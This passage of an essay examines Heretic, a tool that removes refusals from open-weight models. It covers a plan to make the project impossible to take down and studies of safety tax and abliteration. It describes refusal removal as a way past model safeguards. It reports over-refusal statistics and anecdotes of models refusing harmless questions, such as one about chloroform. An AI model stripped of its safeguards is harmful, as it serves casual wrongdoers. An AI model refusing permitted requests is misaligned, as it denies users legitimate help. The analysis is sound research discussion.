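Other licences grant what Weidmann wanted. Willison (2026) reports that in September Meta released a new open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone modify and redistribute the model. He calls the old Llama licences "janky". Apache 2.0 gives users copyright permission to alter Muse Glimmer, but it doesn't settle whether they ought to remove its refusals. Heretic's own licence requires people who distribute a changed version to share their source code on the same terms, so Weidmann accepted that an author may set conditions for people who download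 a work.

### A project that nobody could shut down

Weidmann's infrastructure plan addressed the loss of a whole platform, whereas Meta's notice concerned one family of models. In the GitHub discussion about the Heretic Project, he asked for ideas, including unconventional ones, to prevent any single company or country from cutting off access to it. A contributor warned that if GitHub removed the main repository, other users' copies on GitHub would disappear too.

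He blamed "authoritarian attitudes towards AI" but didn't identify an attacker or give an example. The phrase would fit a government that blocked modified models to stop its citizens from reading about a massacre, but it is a poor description of a company that enforces terms people accepted when they downloaded its model. American politicians had become hostile by then. After the demonstration for members of the House, Representative Andy Ogles spoke of software on "kind of the black market", although NPR pointed out that Hugging Face and GitHub are not black markets.

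Any free software project that depends on one company's servers has reason to keep copies elsewhere. But spare copies of modified models also weaken one of the few controls that still work after release. Bengio and colleagues say that determined people can still find a model after a platform removes it, but that removal is a significant barrier for many casual wrongdoers. Most of these people couldn't have altered a model without a program like Heretic.

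The plan would also have limited Weidmann himself. He could comply with Meta's notice because his project controlled the repositories. If the plan had fully succeeded, he could not have withdrawn a model even if he found something badly wrong with it.

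## Whether safety training makes models less capable

People who complain that safety training makes a model stupid may mean any of these things:

- The model is less useful on the subjects it refuses to discuss.
- It has also become worse at unrelated tasks, such as mathematics.
- Removing its refusals would bring the lost ability back.

Safety training might teach a model to refuse every question about explosives without making it worse at algebra. It might also make the model worse at algebra for reasons unrelated to refusing, and then removing the refusals wouldn't improve its algebra.

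Weidmann clearly thought that refusals made a model less useful on the subjects it refused, since he wrote a program to remove them. In the program's README, he quotes one user who was pleased to get long, well-formatted answers on sensitive topics, and another who liked getting answers that the original model would have refused to give. He made neither of the other two claims in the README, in his comments on Hacker News or in his remarks to NPR, and no known Reddit post of his contains either.

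Refusals make a model less useful on refused subjects almost by definition. One Hacker News user found that GPT would not name the film shown in a still, even though it had the ability to, since it would describe the still in detail and would name a film from a description. Another user, watching an Agatha Christie film, had to argue with GPT-4 for several turns before it would discuss whether chloroform really works the way the film showed. He added that newer models handle such questions much better.

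### How far a modified model moves from its original

Weidmann judged damage by KL divergence, which measures how far one model's word probabilities differ from another's. He reports that, by this measure, Heretic's modified model stayed closer to the original on harmless requests than earlier modified versions did.

At each point in a reply, a model gives every possible next word a probability. Write P(x) for the probability that the original gives to word x, and Q(x) for the altered model's. The divergence is then

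KL = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

added up over all the possible words. If the two models agree on every word, each logarithm is zero and so is the total.

Suppose a question has one right answer and one wrong one, and the original model gives each a probability of 0.5. If an altered model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4, its divergence from the original is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.020. Swapping the altered model's two probabilities gives the same divergence, even though the model is then worse than the original instead of better.

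KL divergence treats the original, safety-trained model as the standard, and any departure from it raises the score, including a departure that repairs something. A low score is a fair sign that Heretic did little damage, but it can't show that safety training had done damage earlier. If anything it counts against the idea of restored ability, because a model whose ordinary answers have barely changed is unlikely to have become much better at ordinary tasks. (It isn't proof, since small differences at each word can add up over a long piece of reasoning.)

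The score also covers only harmless requests, most of which the original model would have answered anyway. It doesn't measure whether the new answers to formerly refused questions are any good. Weidmann accepted some of these limits and wrote that such figures are no substitute for human evaluation. According to a later README, copied by ecosyste.ms, outsiders had tested Heretic's models on standard exams with good results, but the comparison was again with other modified models.

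A low score is consistent with the idea that refusals are largely separable from a model's other abilities. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes evidence for this from several model families, in which researchers traced refusals to particular components. It warns that this evidence covers only some refusals in some models, and does not show that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

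### Tests before and after safety training

To find out whether safety training lowers a model's ability, researchers have to test the model before and after the training. The idea of such a loss, called an alignment tax, is older than today's models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes work by Lin and colleagues, who found that models lost some ability in translation, reading comprehension and general question answering after training on human preferences. The survey defines the tax as a loss that safety training "inevitably" causes, which is a stronger claim than later results support.

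Some of the largest recorded losses are in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an open-weight reasoning model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 harmful requests with safe replies. They did this with two kinds of example, one in which a short, fixed piece of reasoning led straight to a refusal and one in which the reasoning was long. They then tested the model on competition mathematics, other mathematics problems and graduate-level science.

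Training on the short refusals cut the average score from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% the underlying model scored before it was trained to reason. Training on the longer examples reduced the average only to 56.3%, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of test requests, compared with 0.8% after the short refusals and 60.4% before any safety training.

This test is harsh and probably not much like what companies do. The extra training used only harmful requests and safe replies, with no mathematics to help preserve the model's skills. DeepSeek's account of training R1, which Huang and colleagues quote, describes a stage that works on harmlessness and reasoning together. Huang and colleagues also used a broad idea of harm. One request they call malicious asks for the Spanish equivalent of the f-word, which is in any large dictionary. After training on the longer examples, the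 model still answered that request, but with the wrong word.

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), which shares an author with *Safety Tax*, Xie, Huang and colleagues give a likely reason for much of the loss. They suspected that the examples reduced capability because other models or people had written them, in a style foreign to the model being trained. So they had the model reword the examples, then trained it on its own version.

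The experiment used a smaller reasoning model, with 7 billion parameters. Training on the original short refusals lowered its average score from 57.8% to 18.5%, but training on the reworded ones lowered it only to 48.7%. The model gave safe answers 99.5% of the time after training on the short refusals and 96.3% after training on the reworded ones, so it learned to refuse almost as well while losing much less capability. Style explains only part of the loss, since even the best result was nine points below the starting average, and rewording another set of examples recovered only 3.4 points.

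Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, reduced the loss of capability to close to zero. They mixed ordinary problems in mathematics, programming and other subjects with the safety examples, and whenever a safety update would have made the model worse at reasoning, they adjusted it to remove the conflict. Their method lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score by 0.7 points, compared with 2 to 5.6 points for five other methods. They also trained the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

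| Study | Parameters | Safety training | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 32 billion | Short refusals | 63.4% | 32.5% |
| Huang and colleagues | 32 billion | Longer reasoning | 63.4% | 56.3% |
| Xie and colleagues | 7 billion | Short refusals | 57.8% | 18.5% |
| Xie and colleagues | 7 billion | Short refusals, reworded by the model | 57.8% | 48.7% |
| Sun and colleagues | 7 billion | Mixed with ordinary problems | 65.5% | 64.8% |
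| Sun and colleagues | 14 billion | Mixed with ordinary problems | 73.4% | 73.8% |

The three teams used different sets of tests, so the averages are comparable only within a study.

Other studies also report mixed results. *ReSI* (2026) reports that three of four models kept or improved their scores on graduate-level science after safety training, and that their scores on a harder version of MMLU changed by −0.9 to +2.3 points. The fourth, Ministral, lost more. These were single runs, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (2026) found no significant loss in mathematics and programming with its own method, though it promotes the method as causing a smaller loss than its rivals, not as avoiding loss entirely.

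*Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) is the clearest recent evidence on the other side. It tested training a model to learn from a copy of itself guided by written safety principles. Several variants of this training made models noticeably worse, especially on questions that require reasoning about images, and much less on simple questions about a picture. The paper suggests this happens because the model picks up the copy's narrower style of expression along with its caution.

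Safety training can therefore seriously harm a model's other abilities, but a careful developer can avoid most of the harm. *EvalSafetyGap* reaches a similar conclusion, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other. None of these studies compares a leading company's model just before and just after the company's own safety training, so they don't show how much ability, if any, that training had removed from the models that Heretic's users downloaded.

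### Harmless requests that models refuse

A model can keep its exam scores and still become less useful, because mathematics exams seldom contain anything it might refuse. Researchers measure over-refusal separately, with harmless questions such as how to kill a frozen computer program.

Sun and colleagues ran three such tests on their 7-billion-parameter model. After safety training, the average share of harmless requests it wrongly refused rose from 4.67% to 47.67%. When they added harmless requests to the training, with instructions to consider the risk and then answer, the average fell to 22.33%, still almost five times the original rate. It ranged from 10% on one test to 39% on another.

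The abstract's claim of "significantly lower over-refusal rates" is true only by comparison with most other methods. The safety scores also suggest that the good results in mathematics and programming came from the version that refused nearly half of the harmless requests. If so, the paper's best-known claim, that its method eliminates the safety tax, applies to a model that many people would find maddening to use.

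The original model gave safe answers to only about half of the harmful requests, while the version with the extra harmless examples gave them to 96%. SafeChain, a rival method, wrongly refused 2% of harmless requests but answered only 59% of harmful ones safely.

Safety training does not always increase over-refusal. In *ReSI*, Qwen answered 96% of the harmless requests in a standard test before safety training and 98.8% after, and DeepSeek's rate rose from 96.4% to 98.4%. The rates for Ministral and the fourth model, Safin, each fell by 2.8 points. These figures, like those of Sun and colleagues, come from open-weight models, and the hosted models most people use may behave differently. For example, six leading models almost never refused to discuss restricted books.

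Over-refusal is the best evidence for Weidmann's practical case. Someone who runs a model that over-refuses heavily at home may find that it rejects a large share of innocent requests, and a modified version would probably answer most of them. That would make the model more useful, but not better at working out the answers.

### Whether removing refusals restores lost ability

The results of Xie and colleagues give a reason to doubt that refusals themselves make a model less capable. After training on three different sets of original examples, their model was almost equally safe each time (98.4% to 99.5%), but its average reasoning score ranged from 18.5% to 40.7%. If refusing itself made the model worse at mathematics, versions that refused about equally often should have lost about the same amount. The damage seems to have come from other changes made during training, and there is no reason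 to expect that removing the refusals would undo them.

The team also found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse effectively. They take this to mean that safety training mostly activates knowledge the model already has. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep safety training minimal, but it is also consistent with how easily people remove refusals afterwards.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *what does abliteration actually cost*, compares a popular modified model with its original. The modified model scored 83.78% on MMLU, against 84.44% for the original, a difference small enough to be noise. It did clearly worse on TruthfulQA, a test of questions with popular but false answers, such as whether juice fasts detoxify the body. Its score on one version of the test fell from 40.27% to 34.52%.

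If removing refusals had restored lost ability, some of these scores should have risen noticeably. None did, though one group of subjects within MMLU went up by about half a point. According to the post, the altered model may have become more agreeable and so more likely to endorse a common belief. Arditi and colleagues had noticed a similar drop in their 2024 experiments. The publisher of this model calls its own method crude, so a more careful alteration might have lowered the scores less, but that would not show that removing refusals restores ability.

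This result covers only one model and two tests, and safety training may not have made the original any less capable. A better experiment would start with a model known to have lost ability through safety training, such as the 32-billion-parameter one in *Safety Tax*, remove its refusals and repeat the same mathematics tests. None of the studies above did this, so there is very little evidence that a modified model is more capable than its original.

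### Material left out of the training text

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in a model. A developer can also filter the training text so that the model never learns the dangerous material. If the filter works, the model is less capable in the filtered field, as the developer intended.

A low score in that field wouldn't show whether filtering had made the model worse at other subjects. To find out, a developer would have to train two models on data that differed only in the removed text and compare them on unrelated subjects. The studies of safety training above don't make that comparison. Filtering could also remove useful material from neighbouring subjects. A Hacker News user argued that an introductory university chemistry course teaches more "dangerous" knowledge than anything a model refuses to say. That is an exaggeration, but a filter based on that view would remove a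 lot of ordinary chemistry.

Filtering training data can also produce what looks like refusal. Someone in the same discussion posted a chat in which a modified model still wouldn't produce a racial slur. Another user, wavemode, suggested that the developer might have filtered slurs out of the training text. In that case, the model would have learned none and would be making up a reason for a gap it couldn't detect. He proposed asking it to repeat a slur that the user supplied. If it could repeat the word but never produce it unprompted, the cause would be filtering rather than refusal.

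Removing refusals does not add information that was missing from a model's training data. The model's owner would have to supply it in the conversation or by further training. Weidmann's program has the awkward side effect of giving developers of open-weight models more reason to filter training data instead of training models to refuse, because it makes refusals easier to remove. A network defender could get around a refusal by using a modified model, but would find it much harder to replace the filtered information.
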